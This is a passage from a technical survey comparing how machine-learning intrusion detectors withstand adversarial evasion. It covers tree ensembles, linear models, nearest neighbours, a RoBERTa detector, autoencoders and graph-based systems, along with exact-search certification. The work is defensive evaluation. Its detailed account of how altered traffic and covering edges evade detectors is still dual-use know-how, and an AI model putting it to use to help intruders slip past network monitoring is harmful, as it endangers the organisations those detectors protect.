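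Demontis and colleagues trained the surrogate and target on separate data, and the attacks still transferred. But both training sets were random samples from the same collection of images, so the attacker was more like an analyst with access to the company's traffic than an outsider guessing at it. Repeating an experiment on several datasets shows whether a result depends on one recording, but to measure what an outsider could achieve, researchers need to train the surrogate on one network's traffic and the target on another's.

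Even with full access to the data, rankings can change from one kind of data to another. Meskini, Alcaraz and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of Transferable Adversarial Evasion Attack Detection in IoT and Industrial ADS*, used a surrogate almost identical to Alatawi's, with layers of 128 and 64 units. Their records described charging sessions for electric vehicles, with six features such as energy used and cost, and the anomalies were random changes to ordinary sessions. PGD with ε = 0.21 reduced detection as follows:

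| Learner | Detection rate, unaltered | Detection rate, altered | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| XGBoost | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| Random forest | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| CatBoost | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| LightGBM | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.27 |

LightGBM, first in Alatawi's ranking, comes last here, although the four tree ensembles are so close that their order means little. The perceptron again does better than the random forest and XGBoost, even though the surrogate was a neural network. On a second dataset of sensor readings, the tree models also lost more of their detection than the neural networks. None of this data is network traffic, so the results can't confirm the perceptron's resistance in an intrusion detector, but they make it doubtful that LightGBM's lead in Alatawi's ranking comes from the learner itself.

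A surrogate trained on another network's traffic faces obstacles that these experiments leave out. Its features may not match the target's, since even the public datasets share very few. Its scaling may also differ. If the longest connection lasted 120 seconds in the surrogate's data and 600 in the target's, shortening a connection by 12 seconds lowers the scaled duration by 0.1 in the surrogate and by 0.02 in the target. With a weight of 2 on duration in both models, the surrogate's score falls by 0.2 and the target's by 0.04. Even if the same direction of change made records look benign to both models, the altered record would still stop far short of the target's boundary.

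## Why tests of decision trees and forests disagree

Random forests have produced more contradictory results than most learners. In the transfer tests described earlier, JSMA's records never fooled one forest, while 71% of the altered records in Alatawi's study evaded another. Raj and colleagues attribute a forest's near-total failure to its design, yet Zaro proves that a forest still catches nearly every malicious record after any change within a generous budget. Both findings can be true of the forests they describe. The results differ because of how trees divide the feature space and which columns and scales each study used.

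### How thresholds and votes produce a verdict

A decision tree uses threshold tests to send each record to a leaf, and all records that reach the same leaf get the same prediction. Each leaf covers a box in feature space bounded by thresholds. The output is constant inside the box, so its gradient is zero, and it jumps at the boundary, where the gradient is undefined. FGSM and PGD therefore have no useful gradient to follow. In a forest, the overlapping boxes of many trees, often 100 or more, divide the space into much smaller cells, but the output is still constant within each cell.

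Suppose one scaled feature of a malicious record is 0.502, and a forest has three trees. Two of them vote "malicious" if this feature is at least 0.500 and "benign" otherwise. The third tests other features and votes "malicious". Lowering the feature by 0.003, to 0.499, flips two votes, so the forest classifies the record as benign. Raising it by as much as 0.3 changes nothing. In the linear detector from the earlier examples, where this feature has a weight of 2, a change of 0.003 in either direction would move the score by 0.006, far less than the 0.5 needed for evasion.

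The voting rule matters too. If one tree's "malicious" vote were enough to raise an alert, the record at 0.499 would still raise one.

Trees can end up with thresholds this close to real records because ordinary training doesn't take into account how far a threshold is from the nearest records. It tries thresholds halfway between neighbouring training values and keeps the one that best separates the classes. If the nearest benign record is at 0.498 and the next value is 0.502, the threshold lands at 0.500. A split on another feature might separate the same records with a gap of 0.4 between the classes. That split would be much safer, but it would get the same training score.

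### A collapse at the smallest budget

Raj and colleagues gave their random forest the records they had altered to fool their "CNN". The weighted F1 in the table is the average of the twelve classes' F1-scores, weighted by class size.

| Attack function and measure | Unaltered | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, accuracy | 99.98% | 26.8% | 26.6% | 26.6% |
| FGSM, weighted F1 | 1.000 | 0.116 | 0.112 | 0.112 |
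| PGD, accuracy | 99.98% | 26.9% | 26.6% | 28.0% |
| PGD, weighted F1 | 1.000 | 0.118 | 0.112 | 0.139 |

Nearly all the damage occurs at ε = 0.01, and raising ε to 0.1 adds almost nothing. Raj and colleagues attribute this to brittle thresholds, since a tiny change is enough to move a record across a threshold and flip its classification. They argue that neural networks have smooth boundaries that take larger changes to cross.

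The failure is real. The attack used no knowledge of the forest, so one designed for the forest would have done at least as well. But the geometry of trees doesn't fully explain the failure. Any forest with thresholds close to most of its records would show the same sharp drop and plateau, and the geometry doesn't explain why this forest had so many thresholds that close.

These changes seldom fooled even the surrogate, which still scored 95.5% under FGSM at ε = 0.01. It therefore seems more likely that the forest fails under any change to its inputs than that the attack was well aimed. Random noise of the same size would test this. Raj and colleagues added such noise to their test records, but the paper reports no accuracies for it and only recommends preferring the CNN when traffic drifts.

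### Did the forest memorise the recording?

The forest also received the flow identifier and timestamp, which may have given the neural networks shortcuts. A tree can separate a flood from all other traffic with two timestamp thresholds, at the flood's start and end, and score almost perfectly on test records drawn at random from the same recording.

Such a rule would break under very small changes. If the timestamps have a standard deviation of one day, ε = 0.01 shifts a record by 14 minutes, which is enough to move it out of a ten-minute flood. A rule that uses the flow identifier would be even more fragile. If the identifier's numeric codes ran evenly from one to a million, ε = 0.01 would shift a record by about 2,900 places, possibly to a different machine's connections. Nobody could make that change by altering traffic, because the codes exist only in the researchers' preprocessing.

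The scores suggest what the forest did with the altered records. Benign records make up 26.9% of the test set (66,299 of 246,283), so a detector that always answers "benign" has an accuracy of 26.9%. Its recall on the benign class is 1 and its precision is 0.269, which gives

F1 for benign = 2 × 0.269 × 1 / (0.269 + 1) = 0.424

The other classes score zero, so the weighted F1 is 0.269 × 0.424 = 0.114. For five of the six attack settings, the reported accuracy is between 26.6% and 26.9% and the F1 is between 0.112 and 0.118. The forest therefore probably classified almost everything as benign, though this is an inference and not a finding of the paper. A forest would do this if it had learned narrow windows of time and identifiers for the intrusions and classified everything outside them as ordinary traffic.

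The reported figures don't fit this explanation exactly. A forest that labelled every record "benign" would have a weighted precision of 0.07, while the reported values range from 0.26 to 0.80. A few exceptions could account for the difference, because a class's precision depends only on the records given that label. If the forest labelled a single record "port scan" and was right, weighted precision would rise by 0.36. The PGD result at ε = 0.1 requires more than a few exceptions, because an accuracy of 28.0% means that the forest correctly identified at least 2,500 malicious records.

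A bigger difficulty is that the paper's text is hard to reconcile with its table of scores. According to the text, benign classification failed almost completely at ε = 0.01, and brute force was the only category with an F1 above 0.4. If so, the forest was raising false alarms on ordinary traffic, which is a very different fault from missing intrusions. Raj and colleagues saved the confusion matrices, which count how often the forest gave each label to each class, and these would resolve the discrepancy.

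Even if the forest did call everything benign, memorising the identifier and timestamp columns would be only one possible cause. The paper reports no test without those columns. If a forest retrained without them still failed, the case for brittle thresholds would be much stronger.

### Studies in which trees did better

Heydari and Nyarko (2025), in *Evaluating Network Intrusion Detection Models for Enterprise Security*, compared a random forest with a neural network on UNSW-NB15. They ran PGD for 150 steps and set ε as a share of each feature's range. At ε = 0.01, the forest's accuracy fell from 87% to 70% and the network's from 79% to 50%. At ε = 0.05 they scored 49% and 48%, no better than guessing. The forest was more robust only at the smallest ε, and the network was weak even before the attack. It is unclear from the description of the method which model supplied PGD's gradients. If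 the neural network did, it faced a white-box attack while the forest faced only a transferred one.

*Detecting and Mitigating Adversarial Attacks* (Ibraheem, Sanni-Akintunde and colleagues, 2026) can't count as evidence for either side. Ibraheem and colleagues claim that a forest trained on CICIDS2017 resists FGSM and PGD, but the 99.80% accuracy they cite is for the ordinary test set, and they give no separate figure for altered records. They also warn that information may have leaked from training to test data and that using only three features may have made the forest look more robust than it is, though their chart of important features ranks ten.

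Zaro's evidence is much stronger. One test used SimBA, a black-box method that queries the target and changes one feature at a time. At ε = 0.5, the random forest detected 99.8% of the altered malicious records and XGBoost 99.3%. SimBA tries only the two ends of each feature's permitted interval, so it could miss a narrow region between them that the model classifies as benign. Zaro therefore also ran an exact search, which can't miss such a region, and the trees still resisted evasion.

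| Study | Threat model | Features | Unit of ε | Surrogate | Forest after alteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raj and colleagues | Transfer, no queries | 30, with flow identifier, ports and timestamp | Standard deviations | Neural network | 26.8% accuracy at ε = 0.01 |
| Heydari and Nyarko | PGD, source of gradients not named | UNSW-NB15, no removal of addresses or ports mentioned | Share of the feature's range | Not named | 70% accuracy at ε = 0.01, 49% at 0.05 |
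| Ibraheem and colleagues | FGSM and PGD, details not given | Three listed | Not given | Not named | No figure |
| Zaro | Queries, and exact search with full knowledge | No addresses, ports or timestamps | Standard deviations after taking logarithms | None | At least 98.8% detection at ε = 0.5 |

The last column does not show that Zaro's forest withstood changes fifty times as large as those that ruined Raj and colleagues' forest. If durations have a standard deviation of 10 seconds, Raj and colleagues' smallest budget allows a six-second connection to change by 0.1 seconds. Zaro's median multiplier of 1.9 at ε = 0.2 becomes about 5 at ε = 0.5, which could stretch the same connection to about 30 seconds, a change roughly 240 times as large.

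For a probe that lasts one millisecond, the order reverses. A change of 0.1 seconds makes it about a hundred times as long, while Zaro's budget makes it five times as long. Port scans and ICMP floods, which tend to consist of very short connections, make up 48% of Raj and colleagues' test records. Trees place their thresholds among the training values, so a feature with many tiny values and a few huge ones will have many thresholds packed into a range much smaller than its standard deviation. Scaling could therefore have contributed to the collapse even if the forest memorised nothing.

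### Searching for the smallest change exactly

The method behind Zaro's exact search comes from Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*. They state evasion as an optimisation problem:

minimise d(x, x*), subject to c(x*) ≠ c(x)

Here c is the classifier's verdict and d measures the change, for instance as the number of features changed, the Euclidean distance or the largest change to any feature. The verdict is constant within each cell, so only the nearest point of each cell needs checking. But 30 features with 100 thresholds each give about 10⁶⁰ cells, far too many to check one by one. Kantchelian and colleagues proved that even deciding whether any input at all gets a given verdict is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

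They therefore translated the problem into a mixed-integer linear program, a standard form for which good solvers exist. Each threshold test gets a variable p, which is 1 if the altered value is below the threshold and 0 otherwise. Each leaf gets a variable l, which is 1 if the record ends up there. The main constraints are:

p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ p_K, for the K thresholds on one feature in rising order

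Σ l = 1, for the leaves of each tree

Σ v·l ≥ 0, over all the leaves of all the trees

The first constraint keeps the tests consistent, since a value below 0.3 is also below 0.5. The second puts the record in exactly one leaf per tree, and further constraints tie each leaf to the tests on the path to it. In the third, v is the value stored in a leaf, positive if it favours "benign", so the sum must favour "benign". The solver minimises the distance, discarding groups of cells when it can show that none of them beats the best answer so far. In the three-tree example it would return a change of just over 0.002.

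The same program can prove that a record is safe within a fixed budget. If the solver shows that no point within the budget evades the detector, no attack function can succeed on that record within that budget, whatever the attacker knows. PGD can't prove this, because it can fail to find an evasion that exists. The proof also covers real traffic, because any flow record that altered packets produce within the budget is one of the points the solver has ruled out.

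Zaro certified at least 99.8% of malicious records for the random forest at ε = 0.2 and 100.0% for XGBoost. At ε = 0.5, the figure was between 98.8% and 99.3% for the random forest and between 99.3% and 99.7% for XGBoost. The ranges presumably reflect records on which the solver reached no answer. Zaro had not expected the trees to resist evasion so well, because purpose-built attacks had evaded tree ensembles in earlier research.

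Two features of the test may have helped the trees resist evasion. The intrusions in CICIDS2017 come from a few tools with fixed settings, as Flood and colleagues found, so the malicious records may lie unusually far from the benign ones. Zaro's 1% false-positive rate may also put the alert threshold well below a majority of votes. If only 1% of benign records get more than 10 malicious votes from 100 trees, the threshold is 10 votes, and an altered intrusion evades detection only if at least 90 trees classify it as benign. The same trees could be easier to evade if the forest decided by majority.

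On images, exact search gave the opposite result. In 2015, Kantchelian and colleagues trained seven models to tell handwritten twos from sixes and measured the smallest change that fooled each model on 100 images. The boosted trees and the random forest were among the most accurate, with error rates of 0.25% and 0.20%, but they were the easiest to fool under all four measures of change. The comparison was somewhat unfair to them because the solver found their true minimum. The approximate searches used on the neural network and the curved-kernel support vector machine may have missed smaller changes, and so overstated those models' resistance by an unknown amount. Zaro's 2026 result shows that the trees' weakness on digits doesn't carry over to every kind of data.

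### Training trees to keep their distance

If trees are fragile because training ignores the gap around a threshold, changing the training rule should help. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, did this by scoring each possible split under the worst changes an attacker could make. Ordinary training picks the feature j and threshold η with the highest score S. Their version picks the pair that maximises

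RS(j, η) = min S(j, η, altered records)

where the minimum covers every way of moving the training records by up to ε. Their illustration has ten points and two candidate splits. The first classifies 80% of them correctly but runs so close to the points that an attacker can push every one to the wrong side, which leaves an accuracy of zero. The second classifies only 70% correctly but keeps that accuracy whatever the attacker does within the budget. Ordinary training chooses the first and robust training the second.

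Only records within ε of the threshold can change sides, but each can end up on either side. Twenty such records allow more than a million combinations, and training has to evaluate thousands of thresholds. For boosted trees, Chen and colleagues therefore check only four cases: no record moves, all the movable records go left, all go right, or they all swap sides. They use the worst of the four as the threshold's score.

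They then used the exact search to measure how large a change each model could withstand. The table gives the average size of the smallest successful change. Size here means the largest change to any single feature, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Dataset | Change needed, ordinary trees | Change needed, robust trees | Accuracy, ordinary → robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.201 | 0.406 | 96.4% → 97.8% |
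| Diabetes | 0.047 | 0.114 | 77.3% → 78.6% |
| RNA sequences | 0.034 | 0.054 | 96.5% → 88.0% |
| Handwritten twos and sixes | 0.064 | 0.315 | 99.8% → 99.7% |

Robust training made evasion harder on all four datasets, but its effect on accuracy varied. On the digits data, attackers had to change inputs five times as much to evade the model, and accuracy barely fell. On the RNA data, accuracy fell by more than eight points for a modest gain in robustness. A loss that large would be hard to accept in an intrusion detector, where even a small rise in false alarms can overwhelm analysts. The method also improved random forests in a smaller test. Making ordinary trees shallower did not work as well as robust training.

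An approximate search can also overstate resistance. On the digits, a general label-based attack needed an average change of 0.168 to fool the ordinary trees, more than two and a half times the true minimum of 0.064. But the exact search is slow, and it ran out of time on two of the larger models, one trained on spam web pages and one on particle-physics data.

Robust training approximates the worst case at each split separately, which does not guarantee that the finished ensemble is robust, so a tester still needs the exact search to certify it. Robust training also protects mainly against the kind of change it was designed for. Kantchelian and colleagues had earlier added images with at most 28 altered pixels to the training data at every round of boosting. The resulting model was the hardest in their test to fool by changing a few pixels, but it was easier to fool than the original model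 when the attacker made small changes to many pixels.

Later methods give the tester more control over the assumed attacker. According to *Robust Optimal Classification Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2021), TREANT accepts rules about what an attacker can do to each feature but takes a long time to train, while GROOT is faster and accepts a range of allowed changes for each feature. Such limits suit flow records, because some of their features are much easier for an intruder to change than others. None of Chen and colleagues' datasets contains network traffic, so their gains may not carry over to intrusion detectors.

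### Which claims about trees survive

Attackers can evade trees even though trees have no gradient. Exact search doesn't need one, and neither do the label-based methods that evaded trees and forests more than 86% of the time on NSL-KDD.

Zaro's forest has threshold boundaries and is provably hard to evade within the tested budget, so such boundaries do not make every forest fragile. Raj and colleagues showed that a forest with near-perfect accuracy can fail after tiny changes to its inputs, which is a good reason to test any forest before deployment. However, their advice to choose a CNN instead is based on one forest, whose inputs included identifiers and timestamps.

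High accuracy on ordinary traffic does not predict fragility, although Raj and colleagues suggest that it does with their phrase "False Champion Problem". Five of the tree-based learners in Alatawi's study had the same balanced accuracy of 0.98 on unaltered records, but their attack success rates ranged from 0.52 for XGBoost to 0.71 for the random forest.

Whether forests resist evasion better than neural networks depends on the test. Trees resisted better in Zaro's test, but a multilayer perceptron resisted better than the random forest in the transfer tests by Alatawi and by Meskini and colleagues. A defender with a forest of moderate size doesn't have to rely on these comparisons. After removing identifiers and timestamps, the defender can run the exact search on the trained forest, using its real alert threshold and a separate limit for each feature, to find how many known intrusions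 could evade it.

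## Linear, neighbour-based, neural and anomaly-detecting learners

The exact search for trees calculates how far a malicious record must move before the detector classifies it as benign. This distance exists for every other learner too, but is often harder to calculate. A learner resists evasion if the distance is large for most intrusions at a threshold that keeps false alarms tolerable. Many published tests instead measure how well one attack function searched for a way past the detector.

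### Linear models

For a linear model, the distance follows directly from the weights. If f(x) is a record's score above the threshold and w is the list of weights, the shortest route to the boundary has Euclidean length

distance = f(x) / ‖w‖

If the limit applies to each feature separately, the smallest sufficient change is f(x) / Σ|wᵢ|, which gave 0.143 for the linear detector in the earlier examples. A high score alone does not protect against evasion, because doubling all the weights and the threshold doubles every score without changing any input's distance from the decision boundary.

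If one feature is hard to change, an intruder can compensate by changing others more. An intruder who can't change the feature with weight 2 has to change each of the other two (weights −1 and 0.5) by 0.5 / 1.5 = 0.333. A linear detector is therefore harder to evade if its largest weights are on features that the intrusion depends on.

*Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* (2019) notes that the strictest form of a support vector machine finds the linear boundary farthest from the training data. This seems to make it well suited to resisting evasion, but that form exists only when a linear boundary separates the two classes perfectly. When benign and malicious traffic overlap, the usual form accepts some training errors, and some intrusions are on the benign side before an attacker alters them.

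Lowering the threshold by t adds t / ‖w‖ to every flagged record's distance from the decision boundary, but it also causes more false alarms. This trade-off may explain why the linear support vector machine and logistic regression missed fewer altered records than the random forest in Alatawi's transfer test. Both linear models wrongly flagged about 16% of benign traffic, compared with 1% for the forest.

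A high threshold can make a weak detector look robust. Suppose 400 of 1,000 malicious records are floods that score far above all benign traffic, and the other 600 are quiet intrusions that score only slightly above it. With a low threshold, the detector flags all 1,000, and a small alteration hides the 600 quiet ones, so recall falls from 100% to 40%. With a higher threshold, it flags only the floods, and the same alteration hides none of them. Recall stays at 40%, which looks like perfect resistance, although the detector catches the same 400 floods after the alteration at either threshold.

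Alatawi tested linear discriminant analysis and a version of naive Bayes that also scores records with a weighted sum. Both missed about half of the unaltered intrusions, and their losses under attack may have been small because the intrusions they did catch were the easy ones. Alatawi doesn't break the misses down by type of intrusion, which would show whether this was the case.

### Nearest neighbours

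A nearest-neighbour classifier has no weights. If it uses only the single closest training record, a malicious record x passes once it is closer to some benign training record b than to every malicious one. For one malicious neighbour m and one benign neighbour b, the boundary lies halfway between them, and the distance from x to it is

(‖x − b‖² − ‖x − m‖²) / (2‖b − m‖)

If two scaled features place m at (0.1, 0.2), b at (0.6, 0.2) and x at (0.2, 0.5), the squared distance from x is 0.25 to b and 0.10 to m. Since b and m are 0.5 apart, x is (0.25 − 0.10) / (2 × 0.5) = 0.15 from the boundary. The shortest path to the boundary raises the first feature from 0.2 to 0.35 and leaves the second unchanged.

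Other malicious records can block this route. If the training data also contains one at (0.4, 0.5), a record at (0.35, 0.5) still raises an alert because it is very close to that one. The formula gives 0.29 for this second neighbour, so x must move nearly twice as far.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers*, used the formula to guarantee that no change below a certain length can evade the classifier. To calculate that length, they take the largest distance over all the malicious records for each benign training record, and then the smallest of these results. The shortest change that evades the classifier may be longer, because the altered record must satisfy all the conditions at once. They find this minimum exactly by solving one optimisation problem for each benign record, and the guarantee lets them skip most of these problems.

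This calculation takes polynomial time, so the work grows at a manageable rate with the number of training records. The corresponding problem is NP-hard for tree ensembles and common neural networks. The advantage largely disappears when several neighbours vote, because the number of conditions then grows exponentially with the number of neighbours. The guarantee, however, still takes little computation.

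### Do nearest neighbours really resist evasion?

Several experiments suggest that nearest-neighbour detectors resist evasion better than some other learners. *A Review of the Duality of Adversarial Learning in Network Intrusion* (2024) describes one on SYN floods, which overload a server with requests to open connections. The attacker controlled one machine on the network and had no access to the detector. Changing one feature reduced detection by nearest neighbours less than detection by logistic regression, a random forest or a support vector machine. Nearest neighbours add up the differences over all features, so changing one feature affects only one term of the sum. The result may therefore not hold for attacks that change many features.

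Attacks that need a gradient also work badly against nearest-neighbour classifiers. With five neighbours, the share of malicious votes can take only six values, and a small change to the input usually leaves it the same. This probably explains ZOO's low success rate in the nine-learner study. *AdvKnn* (2019) presents an attack that approximates the missing gradients so that methods such as FGSM can use them.

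Even attacks designed for nearest-neighbour classifiers can overestimate the change needed. One earlier method searched only along straight lines from the malicious record to benign training records. In the example with one malicious neighbour, the line to b crosses the boundary after 0.19, while the shortest distance to the boundary is 0.15. Wang and colleagues show that the gap between the two distances can be arbitrarily large.

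Some of the resistance may still be real. Using the exact method, Wang and colleagues found in 2019 that a one-nearest-neighbour classifier made fewer errors than a convolutional network on altered images of digits and clothing. In the nine-learner study of 2024, label-based searches needed larger changes to evade nearest neighbours than most other learners. But these searches give only upper limits on the smallest change that evades a learner, and those limits may be closer to the true minimum for some learners than for others.

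If a test intrusion is identical to a malicious training record, the formula reduces to half the distance between that record and the benign one. This will often be the case in the public datasets, where intrusions are repetitive, whereas a new variant might start much closer to benign traffic. A single benign training record in the wrong place can also make a one-neighbour classifier label nearby intrusions as benign.

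More neighbours would close such gaps, but the theoretical guarantee requires a great many. According to *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints*, earlier researchers proved robustness when the number of neighbours grows at least as fast as √(d·n·log n), for d features and n training records. With 30 features and 100,000 records, that expression is about 5,900, before any constant factor. The paper also gives a more favourable result for a single neighbour, but only where every point's label is certain. Intrusion data doesn't always meet this condition, because malicious and benign flows can have identical records.

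### Neural networks

A neural network's score usually changes gradually, which limits what a small alteration can do. If a change of length d can never move the score by more than L·d, a record that scores f(x) above the threshold must move at least f(x) / L to evade detection. For a linear model, L is ‖w‖, the norm of the weight vector, and this minimum is exact.

In a neural network, each layer can stretch the distance between two records. Multiplying the layers' largest possible stretches gives a safe value for L, provided that the steps between layers add no stretching, and the common ones don't. With three layers that at most double distances, L is 8, and a score margin of 0.8 guarantees safety within a distance of 0.1. With six such layers, L is 64, and the same margin guarantees safety only within 0.0125.

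A deeper network is not necessarily easier to evade, because the changes that one layer amplifies most are seldom the ones that other layers amplify most. Wang and colleagues describe a huge gap, for neural networks in general, between the distances that researchers can prove safe and the smallest changes that attacks find; the smallest change that would actually evade the network lies between the two.

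Alatawi's test can't show whether depth makes a network less robust to evasion, because the altered records came from the deeper of the two networks, which put that network at a disadvantage.

High accuracy doesn't guarantee a large distance from the decision boundary either. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) cites work on data that lies on two concentric spheres, where an accurate classifier can still leave typical points close to the boundary if the data has many features. According to the same paper, most small changes to a record may be harmless even when a few would move it across the boundary, so a test with random noise can miss the problem.

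Gradient masking can make a network seem resistant without moving its decision boundary further from any record. Suppose a record's raw score is 0.5 above the threshold, which the network converts to a probability of 0.62 that the record is malicious. Multiplying the final layer's weights and threshold by 100 raises that margin to 50, and a computer rounds the resulting probability to exactly 1. The gradient of the usual training loss is then computed as zero, so FGSM leaves the record unchanged and has a lower ASR. A label-based search would still need the same change as before, because the boundary hasn't moved.

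A neural network's robustness ranking among learners can also depend on the attack method. On NSL-KDD, the swarm method of Alhajjar and colleagues evaded the multilayer perceptron far less often than it evaded linear discriminant analysis, but their generative method evaded the perceptron more often.

Even the most resistant learner in a comparison may be unsafe. *SIGMA* (2019) tested a neural network, a support vector machine, a random forest and naive Bayes on records altered by a generative adversarial network. The neural network and support vector machine resisted best, yet more than 90% of the altered denial-of-service, password-guessing and infiltration records still evaded detection. The random forest had the highest accuracy on unaltered records, at 99.9%, but detected none of the altered ones.

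### A language model compared with XGBoost

Some recent detectors use a language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text. Atif and Ali (September 2026) compared one with XGBoost in *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML*. They wrote each flow record as a string of feature names and values and used such strings to fine-tune RoBERTa, which is small by current standards, adjusting only about 0.82% of its parameters. XGBoost received the same values as numbers.

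The records came from a NetFlow version of UNSW-NB15. Atif and Ali removed ports, time-to-live, packet lengths and several other columns that might identify the test network, which left 29 features. They then moved each malicious record towards the average benign record in the training data:

x′ = (1 − ε)·x + ε·μ

Here μ is the benign average, and ε is the fraction of the distance to μ that the record moves, not a cap on the change to each feature. If an intrusion sent 16 packets and the benign average is 56, ε = 0.2 raises the count to 24. The method needs no gradients or outputs from the detector.

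Six features stayed fixed because they are categorical, such as the protocol, the type of DNS query and the return code of a file transfer. The other 23 could change, but no value could become negative, packet and byte counts had to be whole numbers, and retransmitted bytes could not exceed total bytes.

Each test combined 15,000 altered malicious records with 15,000 unaltered benign ones. The paper gives F1-scores and false-positive rates (FPR) at each ε. Because the classes are equal in size, recall follows from

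recall = F1 × (1 + FPR) / (2 − F1)

| ε | XGBoost recall | XGBoost FPR | RoBERTa recall | RoBERTa FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | 0.57% | 99.6% | 0.81% |
| 0.05 | 95.1% | 0.57% | 95.0% | 0.81% |
| 0.10 | 94.7% | 0.57% | 96.8% | 0.81% |
| 0.15 | 53.2% | 0.57% | 92.2% | 0.81% |
| 0.20 | 45.1% | 0.57% | 94.5% | 0.81% |
| 0.30 | 59.2% | 0.57% | 92.2% | 0.81% |
| 0.40 | 69.9% | 0.57% | 80.6% | 0.81% |
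| 0.50 | 63.2% | 0.57% | 90.3% | 0.81% |
| 0.70 | 49.0% | 0.57% | 86.7% | 0.81% |

The false-positive rates are constant because the benign records never change, but they still matter. A detector that flags every record has 100% recall at every ε, and if the test contains only malicious records, its precision and F1-score are also perfect. With an equal number of benign records, its F1-score drops to 0.67 and its false-positive rate is 100%.

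RoBERTa came close to flagging traffic indiscriminately when Atif and Ali trained it on UNSW-NB15 and tested it on unaltered traffic from CSE-CIC-IDS2018. It caught 87.1% of the intrusions but also flagged 77.6% of the benign records. XGBoost had the same recall with a false-positive rate of 27.5%. In the evasion test, RoBERTa's false-positive rate was below 1%, so indiscriminate flagging doesn't explain its high recall there.

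XGBoost's recall falls, recovers and falls again as the records approach the benign average. Atif and Ali suggest that the records cross different trees' thresholds, and that some of these crossings move the prediction back towards "malicious". RoBERTa's recall also goes up and down, but over a narrower range.

RoBERTa may partly have been detecting the blending itself. At ε = 1, the 23 movable features in every altered record are set to the benign averages. XGBoost passed these records as benign, but RoBERTa flagged nearly all. Atif and Ali exclude this setting because it amounts to a single record repeated 15,000 times. The result is still informative, because an average of many flows may look like no real flow, and RoBERTa may have learned to flag unfamiliar combinations of values. Moving benign records towards the same average would test this. If RoBERTa flagged those too, much of its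 advantage would come from the way the researchers altered the records.

The evidence for language models has other limits. Atif and Ali trained RoBERTa only once and chose the final version using some of the records they later tested it on. The drift follows the same rule for every record, whereas a determined attacker would aim for whichever nearby benign flow the detector accepts. In *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples*, records computed on surrogates evaded language-model detectors about half the time on average. RoBERTa is also too slow to check every connection on a busy network. It processes roughly a hundred records per second, about 5,800 times slower than XGBoost.

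### Detectors that rebuild normal traffic

An autoencoder raises an alert if a record x differs too much from its rebuilt version x̂. The size of this difference is the reconstruction error:

error = ‖x − x̂‖

An anomaly detector trained on benign traffic learns which features normally go together. Suppose packets and bytes rise together on a network, so benign records lie along the line where the two scaled features are equal. A malicious record has 0.9 for packets and 0.1 for bytes. The closest point on the line is (0.5, 0.5), and the record's distance from it, 0.57, is its error. If the threshold is 0.2, the record must move 0.37 towards the line to avoid being flagged.

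Other changes of the same size can leave the error unchanged. Raising both features by 0.1, for example, moves the record parallel to the line, so the error stays at 0.57. Changing one feature without changing those that normally vary with it can even increase the error. JSMA changes few features, so this may be why few of its records transferred from a neural classifier to the autoencoder-based Kitnet. The low transfer rates show that Kitnet resists records aimed at a different kind of model, but not that it would resist an attack on the reconstruction error itself.

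An intruder therefore evades the detector by making the traffic easier for it to rebuild, which usually means making it more like normal traffic. But an autoencoder that also rebuilds unusual records well can miss intrusions that don't resemble anything on the network. In the example, a record at (1, 1) has no error even if no benign connection was ever that large. To resist evasion, the detector would have to force an intruder to give up something the intrusion needs, such as the volume of a flood.

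Zhao and Hassan (2026), in *A First-Principles Evaluation of Graph-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, calculated exactly how much an intrusion must change to evade a simple detector of this kind, GIDS-Lite. The detector represents each connection by 296 numbers, compresses them to 12 with principal component analysis and uses the reconstruction error as its score. (Principal component analysis compresses data onto a flat surface, while an autoencoder can use a curved one.) For every intrusion that GIDS-Lite caught, they found the smallest change, in standardised feature units, that would bring the error below the threshold.

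The median was 1.8 on CI-2017, a corrected version of CICIDS2017, and 1.9 on OpTC, which records a simulated company network. It was 3.3 on LANL, logs from Los Alamos National Laboratory that include intrusions staged by human testers, and 12.4 on Campus, a large gateway recording with intrusions added by script. Attacks with a budget of two units cut recall by 78 percentage points on CI-2017 and by 60 on OpTC, but by only one on Campus. By average precision (precision averaged over all levels of recall), GIDS-Lite performed best on CI-2017 and OpTC, the two datasets where evasion required the smallest budget.

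Many of the 296 numbers encode which machines are communicating, and an intruder can't change these freely. When Zhao and Hassan allowed changes only to features describing the earlier contact between the two machines, the median rose to 7.7 on CI-2017 and 4.7 on OpTC. Under the same restriction, 98% of the detected intrusions on Campus were impossible to hide at any budget.

### Graph-based detectors

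GIDS-Lite served as a simple baseline for more elaborate detectors that treat a network as a graph, with machines as nodes and their connections as edges. Most of these detectors learn which machines usually communicate and flag unexpected edges. Because an edge's score depends on the edges around it, an intruder may be able to hide a connection by adding harmless ones nearby, without altering the connection itself.

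Zhao and Hassan surveyed nine such systems and rebuilt five. The other four were too slow, needed labelled intrusions for training, or lacked the code or detail for a faithful copy. The researchers could calculate the gradients their evasion test required only for Argus (unrelated to the flow exporter of that name), Euler and VGRNN. Pikachu and Anomal-E remain untested, so their robustness is unknown.

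The test used covering edges, which are added connections that lower a malicious edge's score without raising alerts themselves. For each malicious edge that a detector had flagged, Zhao and Hassan added up to 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 covering edges, chosen with full knowledge of the model. ASR here is the share of flagged edges that became hidden.

| System and dataset | Malicious edges flagged | ASR, 2 edges | ASR, 10 edges | ASR, 50 edges |
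|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argus, LANL | 352 of 440 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Euler, LANL | 407 of 466 | 94.8% | 100% | 100% |
| VGRNN, LANL | 371 of 428 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Argus, OpTC | 1,053 of 1,080 | 14.2% | 97.7% | 100% |
| Euler, OpTC | 1,059 of 1,080 | 31.7% | 100% | 100% |
| VGRNN, OpTC | 96 of 96 | 12.5% | 62.5% | 93.8% |
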